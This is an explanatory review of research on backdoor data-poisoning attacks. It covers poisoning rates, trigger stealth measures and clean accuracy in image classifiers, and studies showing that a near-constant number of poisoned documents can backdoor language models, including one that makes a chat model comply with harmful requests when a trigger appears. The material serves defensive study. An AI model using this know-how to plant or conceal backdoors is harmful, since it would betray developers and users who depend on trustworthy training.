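# How poisoning rate and trigger stealth trade off against clean accuracy in backdoor attacks

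## What a backdoor is, and how its success, cost and stealth are measured

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a particular signal, called the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a small sticker or faint overlay for an image classifier, or an odd phrase for a language model. Attackers usually do this by data poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into the data that the victim then uses to train the model.

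CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes (bird, ship, truck and so on), and another 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker takes 500 training images from the nine classes other than bird, stamps a small white square in the corner of each and changes the label to "bird". A network trained on the result still has 49,500 unaltered images, so it learns to classify ordinary photographs nearly as well as it would have without the attack. It also learns that a white square means "bird", because that is the easiest rule that fits the other 500. It then classifies an ordinary truck correctly but labels a truck with a white square as a bird. A central question in this field is how much accuracy on ordinary images the network loses.

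Research on backdoor attacks dates from 2017, when *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the risk to customers who outsource training to a cloud provider. The attacker was the provider, who could do anything during training as long as the network had the agreed architecture and scored well on the customer's own test images. One of the paper's networks read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs once a yellow square the size of a Post-it note appeared on them. Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described a much weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the training data and could only add a few samples. It also introduced the blended trigger, a picture laid over the whole image like a watermark.

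### Two scores, and what they leave out

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model produces the output the attacker chose. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. An attacker wants both to be high.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, put this double aim into a formula. The network learns from a mixture in which a fraction $\rho$ of the data carries the trigger and the remaining $1-\rho$ is clean. The attack succeeds if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's expected errors on clean and on triggered inputs each stay within a constant multiple of an unpoisoned model's error on clean inputs. A backdoor that doubled the clean error at every sample size would still count as successful, so the definition is too coarse to show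 whether a given attack lowers accuracy by half a point.

Careful evaluations of ASR exclude test images that already belong to the target class, because an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network would otherwise score about 10% just by classifying those images correctly. Chen and colleagues counted a face as recognised only when the model's confidence passed 0.85, which makes their ASR stricter than most. They also tested a wrong key, meaning a trigger of the same general kind that the attacker had not planted, and wanted an ASR of zero for it. Without such a control, a network that assigns every unusual image to the target class could be mistaken for one with a precise backdoor.

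*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their true class. ASR and robust accuracy can add up to less than 100%, since the model may assign a triggered image to a class that is neither its true class nor the attacker's target. Readers who compare papers should check which of the two measures each paper reports. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), for example, reports a "poisoned accuracy" that falls as the attack gets better, from 19.9% to 12.9% in two of its CIFAR-10 experiments.

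Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hide a loss in one class. In the road-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, a backdoor with a bomb-shaped trigger lowered average clean accuracy from 90.0% to 87.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on stop signs and rose by 0.4 points on warning signs, but on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, it fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

### Kinds of poison, and how much of it

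The CIFAR-10 example above is a dirty-label attack because its poisoned samples have false labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep their true labels. For example, the attacker stamps pictures of birds and leaves them labeled "bird". This attack is harder to carry out because the network can learn to classify those pictures from the birds in them and ignore the stamp.

A fixed trigger, such as the white square, is the same on every image, while a sample-specific trigger changes from one input to the next. WaNet, an attack that bends the image slightly, is harder to classify. It applies the same warp to every image, but the pixels that change depend on the image, and Wu and colleagues class it as sample-specific.

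Researchers measure the amount of poisoned data in three ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned samples, here 500. The poisoning rate is their share of the whole training set, here 1%. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) and *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) both define it this way. The class-relative rate is the poisoned share of the target class alone, here 9%, because 500 of the 5,500 training images labelled "bird" after the relabelling are poisoned.

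The gap between the last two measures becomes large with clean labels, because only birds can be poisoned and they make up a tenth of the data. A poisoning rate of 5% means stamping 2,500 images, which is half of all the birds. The highest possible rate is 10%, at which every bird is stamped.

The same poisoning rate can also cover very different shares of the target class on different datasets, so the rate alone doesn't show how heavily that class was poisoned. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran two clean-label attacks at 0.3% on several image datasets. Taken as a share of the whole training set, 0.3% is 150 images on CIFAR-10, or 3% of the target class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images split among a hundred classes, so 150 images are 30% of the class. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 images in two hundred classes, so 0.3% is 300 images, or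 60% of the class.

In dirty-label attacks too, a poisoning rate that is tiny across the whole dataset can be much larger within one class. Chen and colleagues got an ASR above 90% with 57 poisoned faces among some 600,000 images, a poisoning rate just under 0.01%. The dataset covered 1,283 people, so an average person had about 470 images, and 57 additions would make up roughly a tenth of that person's total.

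The poisoning rate also depends slightly on whether the attacker replaces clean samples with poisoned ones or adds poisoned ones to the dataset. Gu and colleagues added copies stamped with the trigger and kept the originals, so poison equal to 10% of the original data makes up 9.1% of the final set. The difference is negligible at low poisoning rates.

### How strong a trigger is, and how visible

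Trigger strength is how much the trigger changes an input. The natural measure is size for a patch and opacity for a blended trigger. Chen and colleagues blend an overlay $k$ into an image $x$ by computing $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where the opacity $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues treat the trigger as a shift added to the input and use the shift's $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, which works for any trigger.

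Many papers instead fix a perturbation budget, which limits how much any single pixel value can change but not how many pixels change. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8, about 3% of the range. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) compares attacks at budgets from 8/255 to 32/255.

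To judge visibility, researchers compare each triggered image with its original by one of several similarity scores.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared pixel error (MSE) between two images on a logarithmic scale. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, it equals $-10\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$ decibels. A higher PSNR means the images are closer, and each increase of 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller MSE. PSNR does not depend on where in the image the errors occur.

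The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within a small sliding window, then averages the scores from all window positions. Identical images score 1. A patch in one corner sharply lowers the scores of a few windows without affecting the others, so the average stays high.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds two images through a trained vision network and measures the distance between the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Identical images score zero. LPIPS matches human perception more closely than pixel-by-pixel measures do, but it also averages over the image, and its score depends on which network is used.

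Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks with all of these on CIFAR-10. Four of their rows show how little the measures agree. (Narcissus is a clean-label attack that changes nearly every pixel by a small amount; its row describes the training images.)

| Trigger | $\ell_2$ norm | Largest pixel change | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 2.84 | 0.811 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
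| Blended overlay | 4.92 | 0.191 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 1.42 | 0.173 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 |
| Narcissus | 3.43 | 0.063 | 24.2 | 0.818 | 0.0545 |

Calling one trigger "fainter" than another means little unless the paper names the measure, because the four triggers rank differently under different measures. The patch's largest pixel change is more than four times that of any other trigger, but its $\ell_2$ norm is smaller than those of the overlay and Narcissus. The patch is plainly visible and the warp is designed to be invisible, yet their LPIPS scores are practically the same. Narcissus has the tightest pixel budget but the worst LPIPS score.

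A measure of stealth should also specify whether it applies to the training or test images. An attacker can use a faint trigger in the training data, which someone may inspect, and a stronger one at test time. On CIFAR-10, for example, Narcissus changes pixels by at most 16/255 in training and 48/255 at test time. A similarity score computed on the training images therefore doesn't measure how the trigger looks at test time.

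### What "stealthy" can mean

Calling an attack stealthy can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

One stealth claim is that the poisoned samples pass inspection. Similarity scores test only part of this claim, because they ignore labels. An inspector can still notice a truck labelled "bird", even if the trigger is invisible. A low poisoning rate makes poisoned samples harder to find, but the chance of finding one also depends on which images are inspected. In the CIFAR-10 example, someone who looks at 30 random images has a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the 500 poisoned images, but this rises to 94% if all 30 are drawn from images labelled "bird", because the chance then depends on the class-relative rate.

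Another claim is that the finished model looks normal, meaning that its clean accuracy raises no suspicion. Gu and colleagues built their threat model around a customer who accepts any network whose accuracy on held-out images reaches an agreed threshold. Those images contain no triggers, so the check can reveal a drop in clean accuracy caused by the attack, but not the backdoor itself.

The remaining claim is that the model evades detectors built to find backdoors. Some detectors examine the network's internal representations, where triggered inputs often form their own cluster. Others look for single channels or weights that respond unusually strongly to the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues measured both kinds of trace across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. They found that a trigger's visibility in the image was almost uncorrelated with its traces in the representations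 and, if anything, negatively correlated with those in the weights. They don't define stealth as evading any particular defence, because defences are incomplete and keep changing. That seems right, since whether an attack escapes the tools of 2023, for example, depends on those tools as much as on the attack.

Stealth figures are almost useless without an ASR beside them, because a backdoor that fails also leaves few traces. In the same study, one attack designed to blend into the internal representations reached an ASR of only 3% on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, so its small traces there don't count as a success.

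### How small a loss of accuracy a test can show

Most claims that a backdoor doesn't lower clean accuracy, or lowers it only slightly, rest on differences of a few tenths of a percentage point. Test sets are often too small to support these claims.

A test set is a sample of all the images the network could be given, so measured accuracy varies from one test set to another. If the network's true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 94% accuracy and 10,000 images, this is $\sqrt{0.94 \times 0.06 / 10{,}000} \approx 0.0024$, or 0.24 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.47 points. For a single class with 1,000 test images, the standard error at the same accuracy is 0.75 points, so a small loss confined to the target class is even harder to detect.

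Testing the clean and poisoned networks on the same images makes the measured accuracy gap less noisy, because both misclassify many of the same hard images. Suppose each network makes about 600 errors on 10,000 test images, and 400 of those errors are shared. Then about 400 images are misclassified by only one network, and the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{400}/10{,}000$, or 0.2 points (20 images). Chance alone produces a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in three.

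That calculation still treats the two networks as fixed. Retraining the same architecture on the same clean data with a different random seed changes the accuracy. Poisoned runs also vary with the random choice of which images to stamp; Wu and colleagues note that attack performance often fluctuates widely when experimenters repeat a run with a new random selection. A difference of 0.2 points in either direction between one clean run and one poisoned run therefore does not prove that the backdoor affected accuracy. If reseeding alone moved accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.2 points, averaging about eight runs of each kind would reduce the training noise in the gap to a standard error of 0.1 points.

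The published figures are about what this arithmetic would suggest. In the CIFAR-10 results of Tajalli and colleagues, the unpoisoned network scores 94.7%. With the patch trigger, the score is 94.5% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 94.7% at 0.3%; with the blended trigger, it is 94.3% and 94.8%. Their table gives one figure per setting and no spread, so differences this small can't show whether poisoning reduced clean accuracy. WaNet has a larger effect. It scores 93.4% at the 5% rate, 1.3 points below the clean network, and on CIFAR-100 it loses 6.5 points, far more than test-set sampling would explain.

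Chance could explain even the founding study's differences in clean error. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored digit recognisers, one for every pair of source and target digit, and reported a clean error at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and in some cases 0.05 points below it. At 99.5% accuracy on the 10,000 test digits, the standard error is 0.07 points, and the largest of 90 chance deviations would be about 2.5 times that, or 0.17 points. The range leans towards higher error, but all 90 networks were compared with the same clean network, so a chance high score for that network would shift every comparison in that direction.

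## How the share of poisoned images changes attack success and clean accuracy

A dose-response curve plots attack success rate (ASR) or clean accuracy against the amount of poison in the training data. For dirty-label attacks on image classifiers, ASR climbs steeply over a narrow range of small doses and then levels off near 100%. Clean accuracy stays almost flat during that climb and falls, if at all, only at much larger doses.

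Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, measured how the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the number of poisoned images, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a common image network of modest size. Their trigger was a picture of an apple shrunk to three pixels by three. They trained ten poisoned networks for each poison count and repeated the experiment three times. Five poisoned images, about 0.01% of the training set, gave an average ASR of 69%, and twenty gave 99%. Fifty gave an ASR of 100% and clean accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 95.3% without a backdoor. The difference in accuracy amounts to ten test images, about half the standard error for a test set of this size.

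The 69% average could mean that the trigger worked on about 69% of images in every network, or that it worked almost perfectly in two-thirds of the networks and hardly at all in the rest. In the second case, an attacker with one attempt would have about a one-in-three chance of almost complete failure.

The attack needed far more poisoned images on ImageNet, which has 1.23 million photographs in a thousand classes. 100 poisoned images gave an ASR of only 3%, and it took 4,000 to reach between 93% and 97%. No measure of dose explains the difference between the two datasets. The 100 images made up 0.008% of the training set, about the same poisoning rate as five images on CIFAR-10, but the poison count was twenty times higher and the class-relative rate was roughly 7%, compared with 0.1%. Part of the reason may be that Lukas and Kerschbaum trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, whereas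 for ImageNet they fine-tuned a network already trained on clean photographs. Researchers have also studied whether the count or the fraction is the better measure of dose in language models.

Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 70.2% both without poison and with 4,000 poisoned images. The poisoned images outnumbered the genuine images of the target class by about three to one, but average accuracy would barely reflect any damage to that class. With a thousand classes, a network that stopped recognising the target class altogether would lose only about 0.07 points of average accuracy.

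### Heavy doses, and a comparison with plain label errors

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, poisoned much larger shares of the images (5%, 10% and 20%). They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and tested three older kinds of classifier instead of neural networks. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both score each class with a weighted sum of the pixels, while a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

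Each model trained on 8,000 images. In the backdoor runs, the chosen share of images received a white square in the corner and the class 0 label. In the label-flipping runs, the same share received a random wrong label and no trigger. The table shows how many percentage points clean accuracy fell for each of the three shares, in order. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Dataset and model | Loss from flipped labels | Loss from backdoor | Backdoor ASR (%) |
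|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.40 / 4.15 / 7.05 | −0.05 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 98.6 / 98.9 / 98.8 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 2.75 / 3.55 / 4.95 | 0.70 / −0.15 / 1.15 | 99.6 / 99.6 / 99.6 |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.75 | −0.05 / 0.30 / 0.50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 1.90 / 3.20 / 5.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.95 | 96.7 / 98.8 / 98.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 5.15 / 6.60 / 6.00 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 3.30 | 99.3 / 99.5 / 99.4 |
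| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.70 / 0.10 | 99.2 / 100 / 100 |

In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, the attack success rate was already at least 96.7% at the lowest poisoning rate, so quadrupling the poison gained almost nothing. The backdoor reduced clean accuracy by less than one point in 16 of the 18 runs. Both exceptions were the linear SVM at 20% poisoning, and the larger, 3.30 points on Fashion-MNIST, is the only marked drop in the study. That drop comes from a single run, because the study used one random seed throughout. The test set had 2,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.95 points at that accuracy. The same model lost more accuracy with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%, which suggests that its score is fairly unstable.

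Label flipping damages the linear models much more than the backdoor attack does, even though both put false labels on the same number of images. A 7 with a flipped label looks like any other 7, so a weighted sum of pixels can fit it only by changing the weights on the strokes that distinguish real digits. The poisoned images all share a nine-pixel white square in the corner, and the model can fit them by giving class 0 a large weight on those pixels. In MNIST the corner is black in nearly every clean image, so the new weights shift all the clean scores by the same amount, and the model's constant term can cancel the shift.

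This contrast did not hold for the random forest, which lost at most 0.75 points of clean accuracy from flipping and 0.70 from the backdoor. An owner who monitored only clean accuracy would probably have noticed neither. The random forest also had the highest clean accuracy of the three models on both datasets, but this did not protect it from the backdoor, which had an ASR of at least 99.2%.

### Why the same dose can work or fail

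Sweeps from 2020 and 2022 found that the poisoning rate at which attack success climbs depends heavily on the network, the trigger and the training method. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of flower photographs. They tested 180 combinations of network, trigger and target class at a single poisoning rate. They give this rate as 10%, but it is relative to the size of a class and amounts to about 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

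Average ASR on CIFAR-10 ranged from 6% to 90%, and both extremes came from triggers that covered the whole image. The lowest was for a faint pattern computed from the dataset and tested on NasNet, a network designed by automated search. The highest was for a sine-wave pattern on ResNet-50. Clean accuracy did not reflect these differences. NasNet's was 93% both with the faint pattern and with a black square that reached an ASR of 74%. Truong and colleagues rarely found the trade-off they had expected between attack success and model accuracy.

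Regularisation, which adds a term to the training objective to discourage some solutions, also affected ASR. The most effective of the four methods penalises a network according to whether an image's nearest neighbours in its internal representation share the image's class. Across 50 networks trained on the flower photographs, it lowered average ASR from 82% to 51% with a marginal loss of clean accuracy. The other methods lowered ASR less, and one did not lower it reliably.

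Truong and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate in 44 runs, all with NasNet and with "truck" as the target class. The sine-wave trigger was already very effective at a class-relative rate of 2%, or about 0.2% of the training set. A square in a random position reached only middling success, even at rates they considered impractical. Accuracy fell steadily as the rate rose, but they measured it on a validation set that was partly poisoned. A network that ignored the trigger would be marked wrong on the poisoned images, so the decline doesn't measure clean accuracy.

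Attack success also depended on how many classes the poisoned images came from. With the same number of poisoned CIFAR-10 images and the sine-wave trigger, ResNet-50 had an ASR of 97% when the images came from all nine non-target classes and 58% when they came from one. Truong and colleagues suggest that the model associates the trigger with the target more easily when the poisoned images come from many classes, because the trigger is then the only thing those images share.

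In the 2022 edition of their benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested eight attacks, including some clean-label ones, on five networks at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 and no defence, ASR rose with the rate in most cases, and repeat runs showed the same trend. Four of the eight attacks, including the simple patch, failed to plant a backdoor in another network, EfficientNet-B3, at 5%. This is only weak evidence that its architecture resists backdoors, because the network learned the ordinary task badly and may simply have learned the trigger badly too. Under the benchmark's deliberately basic training recipe, it reached only 64.7% clean accuracy, compared with 93.9% for PreAct-ResNet18.

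The 2024 edition adds a comparison of four ways of choosing which images to poison. Wu and colleagues found, with four attacks on two datasets, that the choice made a noticeable difference at a 1% poisoning rate and little at 10%. This would be expected if attack success rises with the poisoning rate and then levels off, because a small advantage can't raise the success rate much once it is near its maximum. Two attacks compared only at 10% can therefore look equally good even when one needs far more poisoned images than the other.

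### Why sparse poison costs attack success and not clean accuracy

A simplified model accounts for the shape of both curves. For an image $x$, let $M(x)$ be the margin by which the network scores the true class above the attacker's target class. Suppose that the trigger raises the target's score by an amount $t$, which grows as the network sees more poison. The attack succeeds on the images whose margin is smaller than $t$, so

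$$\text{ASR} = P\big(M(x) < t\big).$$

When $t$ is small, only images with small margins change class. ASR rises sharply as $t$ passes through the range where most margins lie, and once $t$ exceeds nearly all of them, more poison barely raises it. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on $t$, since a clean image has no trigger. Real networks do not add up evidence this neatly, but the model explains why a small share of poisoned images can create a backdoor that works on only some images while clean accuracy stays normal.

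A network can also fit a few poisoned images without learning the trigger. If five trucks with a white square are labelled "bird", it may memorise those five images. Training error is then zero, but adding the square to a new truck doesn't change the prediction. Whether the network learns the trigger or memorises the images, clean images still make up almost all of the training data, and it learns from them as usual. Wang and colleagues' statistical risk bounds predict the same asymmetry.

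### What can lower clean accuracy

At higher poisoning rates, clean accuracy can drop because of missing data, false labels or competition for the network's resources, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

The simplest way poisoning can lower clean accuracy is by replacing clean images, which leaves the network fewer genuine examples to learn from. If, for illustration, error is proportional to $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of clean images, then replacing 10% of the data multiplies the error by $0.9^{-0.5} \approx 1.054$, and a 6% error becomes about 6.3%. Replacing 1% raises it to only 6.03%, a change too small to detect with an ordinary test set. Even replacing half the data would raise it to just 8.5%, so the loss of clean images alone has little effect on clean accuracy over a very wide range of poisoning rates.

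Having fewer clean training images could explain part of some published accuracy losses. Tajalli and colleagues recorded a loss of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 with the patch trigger at a 5% poisoning rate. If the poison replaced clean images, the square-root rule predicts a loss of 0.14 points even without a backdoor. The rule can overstate the effect because some errors would remain however much data the model had. For the random forest on Fashion-MNIST, it predicts a loss of 1.8 points at a 20% poisoning rate, but Khan and Abusaqer measured a loss of 0.1 points.

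False labels reduce clean accuracy when the network cannot distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. For example, many training recipes crop images at random, which can remove a trigger from the corner and leave an ordinary truck with the label "bird". If that truck already looked a little like a bird, fitting it moves the boundary between the two classes, and the network misclassifies some real trucks. The damage should therefore be small when the trigger is easy to detect and larger when the network often misses it.

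Learning the trigger may also use up parameters or training effort that the network would otherwise use for the clean task. This explanation is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because missing data and false labels also lower clean accuracy.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of losing clean images by training a control model on only the clean images that remain, which are 90% of the dataset in a 10% attack. The difference in clean accuracy between the fully clean model and this control is due to the missing data, and any remaining difference between the control and the poisoned model is due to everything else. The control should receive the same number of training updates as the poisoned model, because otherwise its smaller dataset would also mean a shorter training run.

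Neither Khan and Abusaqer nor Truong and colleagues ran this control. Khan and Abusaqer compared each poisoned model with one trained on all 8,000 clean images, so their losses combine all three causes. Their label-flipping runs partly substitute for the control. At a 20% poisoning rate, both attacks left 6,400 images intact, yet logistic regression on MNIST lost 7.05 points from flipped labels and 0.25 from the backdoor. Missing data therefore probably explains little of the 7.05-point loss, and false labels most of it.

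Another solution is to add poisoned images without removing clean ones. Gu and colleagues did this in 2017 by adding stamped copies, and Lukas and Kerschbaum also kept the number of clean images fixed and varied only the poison. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, by contrast, replace each image they poison, so their clean set shrinks as the poisoning rate rises. When the clean set stays fixed, missing data cannot explain a drop in clean accuracy. The near-zero loss on CIFAR-10 with fifty poisoned images is therefore some evidence that false labels and competition for resources also have negligible effects at that dose, though fifty images are too few to show what happens at 10%.

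### What over-poisoning gains and what it gives away

Clean accuracy barely changes as poison is added, so it gives an attacker little reason to stop at the plateau. Lukas and Kerschbaum use the term "over-poisoning" for adding far more poison than the plateau requires. They argue that it makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect, and they tested both claims.

The detector needs a small set of trusted images. It first makes a repaired copy of the suspect network, then searches for a pattern that changes the suspect network's predictions but not the copy's. The better the pattern works, the more suspicious the network is rated. The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a poisoned network above a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.56 with five poisoned images and 0.80 with twenty. On ImageNet, it rose from 0.57 with 100 poisoned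 images to 0.96 with 4,000.

To test removal, they fine-tuned poisoned networks on trusted images equal to 1% of the training set, while pushing each network's internal representations away from their previous arrangement. They counted a network as repaired once its attack success rate was 5% or less, and they stopped if clean accuracy had fallen by more than two points. Repair lowered clean accuracy by about one point in networks poisoned with ten CIFAR-10 images and by nearly two points in those poisoned with 2,000. The number of poisoned images therefore affected clean accuracy, but the loss came later, during repair.

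The evidence that over-poisoning makes a backdoor easier to detect is weaker than the term implies. On CIFAR-10, detectability rose while ASR was rising, then levelled off. The detector's score was 0.76 with fifty poisoned images, no higher than with twenty, and Lukas and Kerschbaum note that it hardly increases once ASR is near its ceiling. These results show that an effective backdoor is easier to detect than a weak one, but not that using more poisoned images than the attack needs makes it easier still.

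Adding more poisoned images makes them easier to find by inspecting the training data. Someone who looks at ten random images from a CIFAR-10 target class has about a 10% chance of seeing a poisoned one if the attacker added 50 images, and a 96% chance if the attacker added 2,000.

When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned networks on clean data, the remaining ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply, so backdoors planted at the highest rates were the easiest to remove. This seems to contradict the claim about removal, but the two findings may describe different parts of the same curve, since 2,000 images is about 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set and Wu and colleagues tested rates up to 10%.

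They explain the fall by saying that a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. In their example, accuracy on the clean images used for fine-tuning was 99% at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. However, the example is a clean-label attack, in which a 10% rate on CIFAR-10 alters every image in the target class, so it is not evidence that a dirty-label attack at 10% does comparable damage.

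With defences that filter the training data, however, the ASR that remained after filtering kept rising with the poisoning rate for most attacks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the filters missed more poisoned samples when the data contained more of them. Whether a high poisoning rate helps the attacker therefore depends on which defence the model's owner uses.

Model size matters too. Lukas and Kerschbaum repeated their tests on CLIP, a much larger network that learns from images paired with text. Completely removing a backdoor from CLIP could lower clean accuracy by up to eight points, but their detector could still reliably detect the backdoor. None of the data-poisoning attacks they tested, on any network, was both hard to detect and hard to remove. An attacker who controlled the training process came closer, with an ASR of at least 75% after repair and a detector score no higher than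 0.66.

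## Whether the number or the fraction of poisoned samples matters in language models

The image experiments did not settle whether an attacker needs to poison a certain number of samples or a certain fraction of the training data. The answer matters more for language models because their training sets are enormous and grow with the model. Under a common rule of thumb, Chinchilla-optimal training, a model trains on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its parameters, the numbers it learns. A model with 13 billion parameters would therefore train on about 260 billion tokens.

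In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Few attackers could plant that much text. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their fraction, a larger training set doesn't protect the developer, and it gives the attacker more places to hide them.

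### The same 250 documents in small and large models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. With three random seeds for every setting, they trained 72 models in all.

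The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure it, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity expresses how unpredictable a text is. If $p_i$ is the probability assigned to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, it equals

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big),$$

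so a perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size tested, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard dataset of 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion. If the attack required the same fraction of poisoned data at both sizes, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

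The final results alone don't rule out some growth in the required number of poisoned documents. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have risen by a factor of almost 2.5 between the smallest and largest datasets without changing any outcome. Those datasets differ in size by a factor of 43 (6 billion to 260 billion tokens), so the required number could grow roughly as the fourth root of dataset size, since $43^{0.24} \approx 2.5$. Measurements during training narrow this range. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, and with 500 documents the curves from all the runs overlapped.

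The poisoned documents were scattered at random through the training data, which makes the result more surprising than the percentages alone suggest. With 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, the largest model read an average of about a billion tokens of clean text between poisoned documents, compared with about 48 million for the smallest model on its standard dataset. If clean text quickly erased what the model had learned from each poisoned document, the longer gaps should have made the attack fail.

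### Why the number of training updates may matter more than the number of samples

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save computing time, they resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an openly released model, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, but attack success rates (ASR) were similar when models had been trained on the same number of poisoned samples.

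One exception to this pattern suggests how the backdoor forms. A model learns in steps, each time making a small change to its parameters to reduce its average error on a batch of samples. When the researchers put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to learn the backdoor. They hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but leave this for further work.

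Pythia's batches contain 1,024 samples. At a density of 50%, two batches deliver 1,024 poisoned samples in two updates. At 10%, the same number of samples takes ten updates. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned updates, the denser schedule wastes most of its samples. In the models trained from scratch, poisoned documents were so sparse that nearly every one was probably the only one in its batch. The number of poisoned documents was therefore almost the same as the number of poisoned updates, so those runs can't show which one matters.

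Another Pythia experiment tested whether clean data seen earlier makes a backdoor harder to learn. The researchers took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches and trained each on ten fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had a high ASR after four poisoned batches, so the fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect.

Learning rate had a much larger effect. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface, cutting the learning-rate setting to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed for an ASR above 80% from 20 to 90. The required number is therefore constant only for a given training recipe.

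### Fine-tuning, and which clean data the experiment diluted the poison with

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. ASR again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly with the language-switching backdoor, passing 80% ASR with 50 to 90 poisoned samples at all three dataset sizes tested in the same range.

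For Llama, an automated search for a simple formula gave

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the poison count and $n$ is the size of the dataset. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and $n$ loses its influence. Solving for an ASR of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required count does rise with the dataset, but only as the logarithm of a logarithm.

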